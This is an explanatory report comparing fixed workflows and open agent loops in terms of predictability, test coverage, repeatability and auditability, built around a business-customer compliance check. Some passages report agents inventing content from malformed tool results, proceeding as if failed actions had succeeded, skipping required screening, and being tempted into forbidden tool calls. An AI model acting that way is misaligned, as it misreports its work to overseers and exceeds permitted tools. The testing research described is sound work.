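# Predictability, testing and auditability of fixed workflows and open agent loops

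## Fixed workflows, open agent loops and the kinds of assurance

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. Companies build systems in which a model takes several steps to finish a task, using tools (functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request) to read documents, query databases or send messages. Every such system has a control flow, the rule that determines which step runs next and when the task ends. If a programmer writes that rule in code before the run, the system is a fixed workflow, even if some of its steps call a language model. In an open agent loop, the model repeatedly chooses the next tool call based on the task and the results so far, and decides when to stop.

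The choice between a fixed workflow and an open agent loop affects how much assurance anyone can have in the system. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. A bank's auditor or a drug inspector needs evidence that someone other than the builder can check.

Most current discussion takes the distinction from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They defined workflows as systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They added that, in practice, an agent is usually just a model using tools in a loop, often with a stopping condition such as a maximum number of iterations. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly excludes applications that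 contain a model but do not let it control how the work is carried out. Everyday usage is looser. Some of Anthropic's customers call a system an agent even when it follows a prescribed sequence, and the programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary on the Anthropic post also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition.

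### One task in two designs

Suppose that a payments firm must check a new business customer before it opens an account. The check consists of a lookup in the company register, a screening against sanctions lists, a check of who owns the company and a risk score. It ends in approval or in escalation to a human reviewer. As a fixed workflow it might look like this:

```
check_business(application):
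    record = registry_lookup(application.company_number)
    if not record.active:                      return ESCALATE   # decision 1

    hits = screen_sanctions(application.company, application.declared_owners)
    if hits > 0:                               return ESCALATE   # decision 2

    owners = read_owners(application.documents)        # language model call
    if owners != application.declared_owners:  return ESCALATE   # decision 3

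    score = risk_score(record, owners)
    if score >= 70:                            return ESCALATE   # decision 4

    return APPROVE
```

The code makes four yes/no decisions, so anyone who can read it can list every route before the first application arrives. One route ends in approval, and four end in escalation, each at a known point. Only one step calls a language model, which extracts the owners' names from share registers and similar papers so the code can compare them with the names on the application form.

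The open agent loop for the same job has six tools: registry lookup, sanctions screening, a document reader, the risk score, web search, and a message to the applicant asking for another document.

```
review_business(application):
    history = [instructions, application]
    calls = 0
    loop:
        reply = model(history, six_tools)
        if reply is a decision:   return reply      # APPROVE or ESCALATE
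        if calls == 10:           return ESCALATE
        result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
        history = history + [reply, result]
        calls = calls + 1
```

The programmer still decides which tools exist, sets the limit of ten calls, and has any run that exhausts the limit escalated. The instructions can include all four checks, but the code doesn't force the model to make them. The model may discover that the company changed its name last month, search the web for the old name and screen both names, which the fixed workflow has no step for. It may also return an approval after two calls without screening anybody. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and results, and in this design nobody specifies it in advance.

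### Designs in between

Few real systems match either listing exactly. Harrison Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, wrote that nearly all the systems his company sees in production combine workflows and agents. He preferred to ask how "agentic" a system is, a phrasing he took from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Chase's company makes LangGraph, a framework for building such combinations, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the published designs support it.

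Several of these designs come from the Anthropic post. In routing, a model classifies the input and code sends it down one of several prewritten branches. The payments firm, for example, could sort applicants into companies, partnerships and charities, each with its own fixed check. In an evaluator-optimizer design, one model call produces a draft and another criticises it, in a loop. Code fixes the two roles and their order, but the number of rounds depends on the critic's verdicts. An orchestrator-workers design is closer to an open loop because a central model splits the task into subtasks that nobody listed in advance.

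Other designs start with an agent and restrict what it can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, describes hard-gated processes, in which the agent cannot skip or reorder steps. An agent that writes software, for example, must write the tests first, run them and repeat until they pass. *FAOPs* (2026) proposes giving one generic agent loop a written procedure and a list of permitted tools, so that the same software can handle customer onboarding, compliance checks or payments depending on the procedure. The steps are written before the run, but a model carries them out. In *GraphFlow* (2026), the agent only selects a workflow diagram from an approved collection and fills in the parameters, and a separate engine executes the diagram.

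Dynamic workflows are harder to classify. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) announced them for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The model writes a script for the task, and ordinary software runs the script, which starts further agents. In its documentation, Anthropic describes the difference from other agent designs as "who holds the plan". A user can read the script before allowing it to run, and can save it for reuse. Calls to the clock and random-number generator fail inside the script, so a relaunched run repeats the same calls to agents. Each run meets the definition of a fixed workflow, but the model writes a new script for each new task, so tests of one script are poor evidence about the next. The agents that the script starts can also choose their own tool calls.

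### Step variability and path variability

Two runs of a system on the same input can differ in two ways. Step variability is a difference in what a given step outputs, such as when the model reads an owner's name as "J. Okafor" in one run and "Jane Okafor" in the next. Path variability is a difference in which steps run, or in what order. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "natural language variability" and "flow variability". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) further divides the path into the types of action an agent takes and their sequence. In its example, a customer-service agent completes three types of action on some attempts but only issues the refund on others.

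Abel Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured both kinds of variability in open agent loops. He ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, for 1,140 runs in all. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so every difference between runs came from the model. Each run could take at most ten iterations.

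To compare paths, Yagubyan counted the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one run's list of tool names into another's. He divided that number by the length of the longer list and subtracted the result from 1. In the business-customer check, the orders "registry, sanctions, documents, score" and "registry, documents, sanctions, score" differ by two substitutions out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. To compare arguments (the values the model passes to a tool), he divided the number of field-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number that appear in either. Two calls that agree on the country but write the company name differently share one pair out of three.

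The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The wording of the final answers matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Deliberately vague requests lowered the two similarity scores to 0.79 and 0.52. This is consistent with *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), which suggests that unspecified details leave agents room for behaviour their designers did not foresee. The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 does not cleanly separate variation in steps from variation in paths, because a step at which two runs called different tools also scores zero for its arguments. The study has a single author, short tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, so its figures are weak evidence of how consistent current systems are.

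Variation in path was also associated with failure. Combinations of model and task that scored 0.90 or more for tool order produced correct results in 90.2% of runs, against 61.2% for the rest. Harder tasks may well lower both the tool-order score and the share of correct results, so this does not show that a steadier path would have produced better results. Differences in arguments had no significant link to failure. Yagubyan's explanation is that most of the differing arguments were equivalent, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a lookup that ignores capitals. A sanctions search may be more sensitive to how a name is spelled.

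A fixed workflow that contains model calls removes only path variability. If a programmer fixed the order of tools in Yagubyan's tasks, the score for tool order would rise to 1 by construction, but any argument that a model still filled in could vary as before. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026), which turns standard business-process diagrams into running software, acknowledges that its diagrams constrain when an agent runs but cannot guarantee that the agent's result is correct. Even path variability remains to some extent when a branch depends on a model's output. In the code above, decision 3 depends on names that a model extracted. If the model reads "Jane Okafor" today and "J. Okafor" tomorrow, the same application can pass today and escalate tomorrow. Step variability has then changed the run's route, although a reader could have listed both routes beforehand.

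### Four properties

Arguments about the two designs often run together four properties that can come apart.

Predictability before the run means that someone can tell, before an input arrives, which steps the system may take and in what order. The fixed check has five possible routes, which can be listed in advance, but for the loop one can only say that it will make at most ten calls to any of six tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success. An agent could do well on that measure even if nobody could predict which steps it would take.

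Testability concerns how much testers can learn about untested runs from a finite set of tests. A system has repeatability if a second run on the same input follows the same steps to the same result. Without repeatability, a tester may be unable to reproduce a failure or confirm that a repair has worked. Auditability concerns review after a run and requires an audit trail, a record from which someone else can establish what the system did, in what order and on what evidence. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditors' work.

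A loop that logs every call can leave a full trail of a run that nobody could have predicted, while a fixed workflow that stores only its verdicts is predictable but almost impossible to audit. None of the four properties guarantees a right answer, since a system can make the same mistake every time. Chase similarly qualifies his own rule that a system becomes less predictable as it becomes more agentic. He writes that reliability and predictability are closely related in practice but do not correspond completely.

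### The two claims

Advocates of fixed workflows argue that people can test a path they know beforehand and certify what they have tested. *GraphFlow* describes a design meant to reduce variation by "stabilizing control flow, isolating nondeterminism at explicit boundaries" and producing traces that an auditor can replay. Anthropic's guide for business customers, *Building Effective AI Agents*, recommends fixed sequences for compliance checks and regulated settings because they provide "clear audit trails". A firm can map the whole process, estimate its cost and trace a fault to one stage. Existing certification practice gives the advocates' claim some support. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software, and that certification in safety-critical fields generally demands consistent behaviour and bounded failures.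 They draw on that practice to design measurements for agents, and do not argue for fixed workflows.

The opposing claim is that a fixed path fails on cases its designer didn't foresee, and that nobody notices when it does. OpenAI's guide compares a traditional fraud-detection system to a checklist that flags transactions by preset criteria, and an agent to an experienced investigator who can spot suspicious activity "even when clear-cut rules aren't violated". The guide adds that large rule sets become costly to update and prone to error. OpenAI sells the models, and its guide offers no measurements to support the analogy. But Anthropic's business guide, which praises fixed sequences, also grants that they lose flexibility on edge cases and novel scenarios. It names compliance checks as a natural use for fixed sequences and customer onboarding as a process whose exact steps nobody can determine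 in advance, yet the check on a new business customer is both a compliance check and part of onboarding.

An applicant's declared owners might be real people, match the share register and appear on no sanctions list, while a contract among the submitted documents gives control of the company to somebody else. The workflow above has no step that looks for such a contract, so all four decisions favour the applicant, the code returns an approval, and the log looks like that of any other approved company. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error. Someone who holds the second claim would expect an agent with a document reader to find the contract and ask about it, but someone who holds the first would answer that nobody can say before the run whether the agent will open that document.

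## Test coverage when code or the model chooses the path

A tester who cannot predict what a system will do can still run it many times, and then needs to know how much of the system those runs tested. For ordinary code, programmers measure this as coverage, the share of the program that a set of tests has reached. Statement coverage counts instructions, branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision (two for a yes/no decision), and path coverage counts complete routes from start to finish.

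### Counting paths in the fixed workflow

The check on a new business customer has four yes/no decisions, and so eight branches. Five applications, one for each of the check's five paths, cover every statement and every branch.

Suppose the firm now wants its reviewers to see every problem with an application at once. The programmer changes the code so that each failed check adds a reason to a list and the run continues. An empty list at the end means approval. The code still has four decisions and eight branch outcomes, but the decisions are now independent, so the number of paths rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. An application that fails all four checks executes every statement but only four of the eight branch outcomes. A second application that passes all four checks brings branch coverage to 100%. Those two tests would miss a fault that appears only when the sanctions check fails and the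 ownership check passes. Full path coverage would include that combination, but it would require 16 tests.

Cyclomatic complexity offers a compromise. For code made of yes/no decisions, it equals the number of decisions plus one, so both versions of the check score 5. The score is the size of the largest set of paths in which no path can be formed by adding and subtracting the steps of the others. In the second version, one such set contains the path on which every check passes and the four paths on which exactly one check fails. The path on which the first two checks fail can be formed from this set by adding the steps of the two matching single-failure paths and subtracting those of the path on which every check passes. Five tests, one for each path in the set, cover every branch and try each failure separately. Testing every path can be impractical even without language models, since 20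 independent decisions in a row have more than a million paths.

### Counting paths in the loop

The agent loop is the simpler program by these measures. Its code has two decisions: whether the model's reply is a verdict and whether the number of calls has reached ten.

| | Check that stops at the first failure | Check that collects all reasons | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decisions in the code | 4 | 4 | 2 |
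| Branch outcomes | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Paths through the code | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Possible sequences of tools | 4 | 1 | 72,559,411 |

Two runs are enough for full branch coverage of the loop: one that calls a tool and then returns a verdict, and one that uses up all ten calls. The 100% figure would be accurate but nearly useless, because the model supplies the choice of tool as a value, and branch coverage counts only the branches written in the code.

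The last row of the table counts those choices. With six tools there is one sequence of length zero, 6 of length one, 36 of length two, and so on up to ten calls:

6⁰ + 6¹ + 6² + … + 6¹⁰ = (6¹¹ − 1) / 5 = 72,559,411

Trying each sequence once would take 138 years at one run a minute. The sequence count also leaves out variation in the arguments, such as which company name the model enters in the registry lookup.

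A tester also cannot make the model take a particular path, whereas in the fixed workflow an application from a dissolved company always sends decision 1 to escalation. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a way to control the path during tests. The tester replaces the model with prepared replies (known as mocking), records each run and checks the record automatically. Prepared replies can repeatably send the loop's code down any route, but they cannot show which route the model would have chosen. The evidence for the method's benefits comes from case studies, and according to the paper, nobody has yet measured them at scale.

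Another response is to count something smaller than a whole sequence. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, drew systems of cooperating agents as graphs and counted the agents, the tools each agent may call, the tools each must not call, and the routes by which one agent hands work to another. The business-customer loop would have seven such items, one agent and six permitted tools. The ten publicly available systems they tested had 403. For each permitted tool and each handover, they had a language model write a request meant to trigger it, and revise the request up to five times if it didn't.

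The requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool calls and 31 of 41 handovers. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, without explaining the difference. Many of the missed calls and handovers were two or more handovers from the starting agent, or involved specialists with overlapping jobs. Others occurred because the test software could not call certain objects. In one system, an agent answered a request for Spanish output itself, and handed over to the Spanish-speaking agent only after the wording explicitly allowed a transfer. Requests designed to tempt agents into forbidden calls succeeded for 23 of 248 forbidden combinations. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation only once, with one small model, so the rates are rough. They also state that even full coverage of the graph would not guarantee correct output. When they gave an agent a malformed tool result, it sometimes invented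 plausible content from it. The test still passed because it checked only that the agent made the call and replied without crashing.

### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

Many of the 72.6 million sequences are absurd, such as ten web searches in a row, and a competent model may never produce them. It would be more useful to count the paths that the agent takes on the inputs it receives. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026), a technical report on a software library for testing agents, proposed a way to estimate this number.

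Bhardwaj defines a decision path as the ordered list of a run's actions, each paired with the tool it used, if any. Two runs that call the same tools in the same order therefore count as one path even if their arguments differ. Decision-path coverage is the number of distinct paths observed, divided by an estimate of how many exist. If an agent follows a graph laid out in code, the tester can list the paths up to some maximum length. For an open loop, Bhardwaj uses Chao1, a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao, with which ecologists estimate the number of species in a habitat from the animals they have caught. If *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f₁* the number seen exactly once and *f₂* the number seen exactly twice, then

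estimated total = *d* + *f₁*² / (2 × *f₂*)

Suppose the payments firm draws 200 old applications at random and runs the loop once on each. The runs follow 44 different paths, of which 20 appear once and 8 appear twice. Chao1 gives an estimated total of 44 + 400/16 = 69 paths, so the tests have covered about 64% of them. Many paths seen only once suggest that the tests have missed many others by chance, whereas few would remain to be found if nearly all the rare paths had appeared twice.

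A related estimate, Good-Turing, gives the chance that the next run takes a path nobody has seen. It divides the number of paths seen once by the number of runs, here 20/200, or 10%. This works because 20 of the 200 runs took a path that occurs in none of the other 199, so each of those runs would have been new had it come last. The 10% is compatible with the 64% because the unseen paths, though there are at least 25 of them, together account for only about a tenth of runs.

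Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, had already applied both kinds of estimate to ordinary software, treating each program path as a species and each test input as a captured animal. He tested estimators of this family on six open-source programs, using a tool that generated inputs automatically for a combined 8.2 months. Their bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. AgentAssay has no comparable check. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and reported costs, response times and the detection of changed behaviour, but no figures for path coverage. It is therefore an open question how well Chao1 works for language-model agents.

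Both estimators assume that the runs are independent draws from one unchanging source, and that each run belongs to exactly one path. Agent tests can easily break the first assumption. Bhardwaj notes that a model provider may return stored replies to repeated requests, or update the model halfway through the tests. The choice of inputs matters as much. If the firm had run 20 applications ten times each, the 10% would mostly apply to further runs on those 20 applications. If testers had picked difficult cases, as good testers often do, it would apply to difficult cases and not to the firm's ordinary customers.

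Another weakness of Chao1 is that it comes close to the true total only if the unseen paths are about as likely as those seen once. If many of them are much rarer, the true total can be far higher, so 69 is best read as a minimum and 64% as the most that coverage could plausibly be. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the score can also fall as testing continues, even though the testers have learned more. If run 201 takes a new path, the estimated total rises to about 73 and coverage drops from 64% to 62%.

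The results also depend on what counts as the same path. If the definition included the exact wording of every argument, almost every run could be a different path. Good-Turing would then put the chance of a new path near 100%, and Chao1 might have no paths seen twice to divide by. Leaving the arguments out avoids this problem but hides errors in them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error when a long series of tests has exposed none. With paths, that bound holds only if an error would produce a new path. An agent that screens a misspelled name follows the same path as one that screens the right name, so 200 clean runs and a 10% chance of a new path would not show that the risk of a missed sanctions hit is at most 10%.

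### What existing test suites reach

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reported what the developers of ten well-known open-source agents had actually tested. Each project had at least 10,000 GitHub stars (a rough sign of popularity), a recent release and a test suite that the researchers could run. The projects ranged from about 13,000 to 851,000 lines of code and included OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and the programming agents OpenHands, Aider and Kimi Code.

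Xiong and colleagues studied the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs tools, stores the history and applies permissions. They looked for harness code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. Their analysis program marked every place where the harness calls a model and followed the returned values through assignments, function calls and conditions until it found no more dependent code. On average, this model-dependent code made up 22% of each project's lines but 32% of its branches, because much of it parses replies and determines how to handle them.

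The developers' own tests covered 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in model-dependent code, averaged over the ten projects. Xiong and colleagues also planted small artificial faults, one at a time, to measure how often the tests would detect a mistake. At least one test failed for 34% of the faults. Some of the missed faults were in code that no test ran, while others were in code that tests ran without checking its effects closely enough. Model-dependent code was not consistently less covered than the project as a whole. Its line coverage was lower in eight of the ten agents, but its average branch coverage was slightly higher, at 41% against 37%.

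The researchers drew a random sample of 700 predicates from the model-dependent code. A predicate is the condition that a branch tests, such as "calls == 10" in the loop above. Two annotators independently sorted the predicates by purpose and agreed very closely (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). About 26% of the predicates were fully covered, meaning the existing tests exercised every outcome, and half were uncovered, meaning the tests exercised none.

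Coverage was lowest for orchestration, the code that controls how the agent's work proceeds. Tests fully covered only 14 of its 98 predicates and never reached 62. They fully covered 63 of the 165 predicates that handle tool calls and 15 of the 30 that enforce a policy. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a tester can construct variants of a tool call from its declared format, while an orchestration decision often depends on earlier replies and results that the test must first recreate.

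Since the harness is fixed code, this result does not directly measure the openness of agents. Tests could fully cover all 98 orchestration predicates without showing which tool the model prefers on an unfamiliar application. The study shows that developers also fail to test much of what conventional methods could cover. Coverage of model-dependent branches ranged from 7% in RD-Agent's test suite to 83% in Kimi Code's. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's coverage to reusable test components that imitate valid model replies and tool results.

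The researchers then built HarnessTester, a tool that uses a language model to write tests for such code. Within two hours per project, its tests raised the number of fully covered orchestration predicates from 14 to 41 of 98, calculated from the reported percentages. It also exposed 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by publication. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its code for removing passwords and other secrets from the saved history missed values inside nested lists, so a secret could remain there. The confirmed bugs are harder to dispute than the comparison with rival test generators, which comes from the tool's own designers.

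*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) found similar evidence in a broader sample of 157 open-source agent projects. The projects' quality checks concentrated on basic functions and on restricting high-risk actions. The study concluded that these practices do not consistently keep model-influenced behaviour within bounds.

### Judging a trajectory or its result

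Developers can record the trajectory of every agent run and could write tests directly against these records, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that they seldom do. The paper attributes this first to the tools. Developers usually inspect trajectories in monitoring products such as LangSmith and Langfuse, which are separate from the frameworks that run their automated tests. A developer who spots a wrong tool call while debugging fixes the immediate problem but rarely turns the observation into an assertion, a condition that a test checks automatically on every later version. Common test frameworks also have no built-in way to express conditions on a sequence of tool calls.

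The second difficulty is specifying what counts as an acceptable trajectory, and better software would not remove it. The same request can have several correct answers and several reasonable routes to each. A test that requires one recorded sequence will fail on good runs, and the developer may not know whether a failure comes from a defect or ordinary variation. Huo and colleagues add that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent has been tested enough, so teams choose their own edge cases and tolerable failure rates. Their article is a position paper and doesn't count how many projects include trajectory assertions, but its account is consistent with the low coverage of orchestration code that Xiong and colleagues measured.

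An assertion can check a single condition instead of prescribing a whole sequence. For example, the payments firm could require every run that ends in approval to have called the registry, the sanctions screening, the document reader and the risk score at least once each. About 31.8 million of the 72.6 million possible sequences satisfy that condition. One line of test code can therefore pass or fail any sequence, including those that nobody has seen. However, it checks only the runs that take place, and it would also have to inspect the arguments to catch a screening of the wrong name.

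Many different trajectories are equivalent for the firm's purposes, which weakens the argument from large numbers. If two lookups only read data, their order makes no difference, and an extra web search may be harmless. Testers can also ignore the route and check only the final state of the system. Huo and colleagues name two sets of agent tests, τ-bench and OSWorld, that assess the state an agent leaves behind as well as its answer. For the business check, a final-state test would look up whether the account is open, whether the file contains the right owners and whether any other record has changed. One such test can accept thousands of routes. Similarly, engineers who test automated vehicles count traffic situations rather than paths through the code.

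Final-state tests work best when the final state records everything that matters. If an agent approves an honest company without screening anybody, the account looks the same as it would after a proper check, so the test passes. If the law requires the firm to do the screening, testing should cover whether it happened too. Huo and colleagues also warn that side effects, such as messages to outside services, are hard to verify unless the test environment closely resembles the real one. An agent could reach the right verdict after sending an applicant three unnecessary requests for documents.

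Even 100% branch coverage of the fixed workflow also doesn't show whether the language model will read the next document correctly. Two sets of documents can exercise both outcomes of decision 3, one in which the names match the application and one in which they differ. But the step before it passes submitted documents to the model, and the possible texts are unlimited. The next share register may be a poor scan or may list a trust as the owner. Ordinary code has a milder form of this problem, since a branch that works for one value can fail for another. But a tester knows to try 69 and 70 for the risk score, while text has no such obvious boundaries. In Xiong and colleagues' sample, 60% of the predicates that examine model-generated text were uncovered, among the highest shares they report.

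Coverage also counts only the branches somebody wrote, so it doesn't reveal that the workflow lacks a branch for the contract that hands control of a company to an outsider. Testers have to sample the reading step, as they do the loop, but in the workflow they can sample one step at a time. The reading step there always receives the submitted documents, so the firm can run it alone on a few hundred share registers whose owners it already knows and count the errors. In the loop, what the document reader receives depends on what the model did before, so the same registers would test the reader but not the situations in which the agent chooses to use it.

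## Repeating a run: variability, sample sizes and model updates

Sampling a model's behaviour takes many runs, whether of one reading step or a whole loop. How much a tester can learn from those runs depends on why they differ.

### Why the same input can give a different run

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores to probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the output should be the same every time, but in practice it often varies. Rabanser and colleagues could not change the temperature of the reasoning models they used, which write out intermediate working before they answer.

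Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes the variation at temperature zero mainly to how servers combine requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests as a batch, and its processors may split their sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one the model picks. Some models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token goes to.

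The Lab asked one model for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the Lab switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

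Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of each program's mode against a strict definition, which requires scores to match bit for bit when the model, configuration, prompt and random seed are the same. Three of the four versions passed every test with a Llama model, but all four failed some tests in every category with a Gemma model. The categories included batch size, how the server splits a long prompt and whether it reuses stored work. The output text can be the same even when the scores differ. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it ran more slowly than vLLM and SGLang in their normal modes.

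Few live services offer such guarantees, possibly because deterministic output is slower to produce. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required deterministic output cut the throughput of an 11-request batch by 56%, because all the requests had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown through scheduling, arguing that determinism does not require full independence from batch size.

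Even if inference were deterministic, a repeated run could differ for two reasons. Tool results change when a company files new accounts, a search engine updates its index or a database times out. The provider may also update the model, sometimes without changing its name.

A fixed workflow removes none of these sources of variability. Its reading step still runs on a busy server, its registry lookup returns whatever the register holds that day, and a new model may read the same documents differently. The workflow reduces only path variability, and does not eliminate it.

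### How an early difference spreads

In the agent loop, every model call receives the whole history of the run. Suppose the model searches the register for "Okafor Trading" in one run, which returns two companies, and for "Okafor Trading Ltd" in another, which returns one. Every later model call then has different inputs in the two runs, so the model may choose different tools even if inference is deterministic. The fixed workflow instead takes the names for the sanctions screening straight from the application form.

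Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The agents took similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more, and agents that could solve a task often did so in only some of the runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

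Small error rates also accumulate over a long run. If a run needs ten steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently 98% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

For the whole run to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed workflow with ten model calls. The business-customer workflow makes only one model call, so if that reading step is right 98% of the time and the rest of the code works, the workflow succeeds 98% of the time.

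Steps in a loop are unlikely to be independent. A wrong company name in the first call can make every later step wrong, but an agent that notices an empty search result can correct its mistake. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. On average across 14 models, they attributed 80% of failures to agents that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

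### Succeeding every time

The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Unlike an average success rate, it shows whether a system fails on the same tasks every time.

Two systems can both succeed on 90% of runs and have very different pass^8 scores. If one has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the other always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. Retrying would not help the second system, but if testers can identify the kind of task it fails on, they can send such tasks to a person. They cannot do that for the first system, which is equally likely to fail on any task. They can retry it, though, if they have some way to recognise a bad result, and eight attempts would almost certainly include a success.

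Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between real models. They ran each of 507 tasks 20 times and checked the final state of the database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs and Kimi-K3 on 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. On pass^20, they scored 47.5% and 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. Every run included a simulated customer whose replies could vary, so some of the inconsistency may not come from the agents.

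Agents can also fail the same way every time, as fixed code can. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got the same task right on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur.

To estimate pass^k for one task from *n* runs with *c* successes, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

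C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. However, if the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula gives the right answer on average over many sets of ten runs, but the estimate from a single set is very noisy when *k* is close to *n*. Averaging over hundreds of tasks makes it more reliable.

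### What makes computer-use agents unreliable

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) examines why an agent that can complete a task does not complete it every time. The study used 361 tasks from OSWorld, in which an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. One agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

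The researchers considered three sources of unreliability: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's plan. For each, they changed the conditions, ran every task three times and compared each task's results with a baseline.

To test the effect of randomness, three smaller models were run at temperature zero with batch-invariant routines. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Qwen still succeeded on 29.3% of individual runs under the deterministic setting, so its runs still differed, presumably because the desktop did not behave identically each time. When the agents also had to reuse one written plan, OpenCUA scored 18.8%, UI-TARS 16.9% and Qwen 21.9%. Only OpenCUA beat both its original baseline and its score with deterministic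 output alone.

The other experiments used larger models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each solved on all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Original instructions, desktop appearance varied | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clarified, with a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
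| Clarified, with a refined version of that plan | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

Cosmetic changes to the desktop, such as a different wallpaper, cursor size or time zone, significantly reduced Claude's reliability. Clarifying the instructions had a larger effect for GPT-5. One ambiguous task was to make Times New Roman "the default font". The agent changed the default for the open document, while the test checked for a change to the program's settings for all documents. In a fixed workflow, the programmer decides what such an instruction means once, when writing the code, but may decide wrongly.

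The gain from clarification is probably larger than a real user would get, because GPT-5 wrote the clarifications after seeing the code that grades each task, and the researchers corrected 25 of them by hand. They also told the system which earlier runs had succeeded before it extracted a plan. Even with that help, Claude was less reliable with the first plan than with no plan.

The plan experiments also don't show what would happen if code enforced the order of steps, because the plans were text in the agent's instructions and the agent could adapt them to what it saw. Later experiments on compiled workflows examine that case. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write that fully deterministic programs can be highly reliable under fixed conditions but may fail catastrophically when conditions change.

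### How many clean runs are enough

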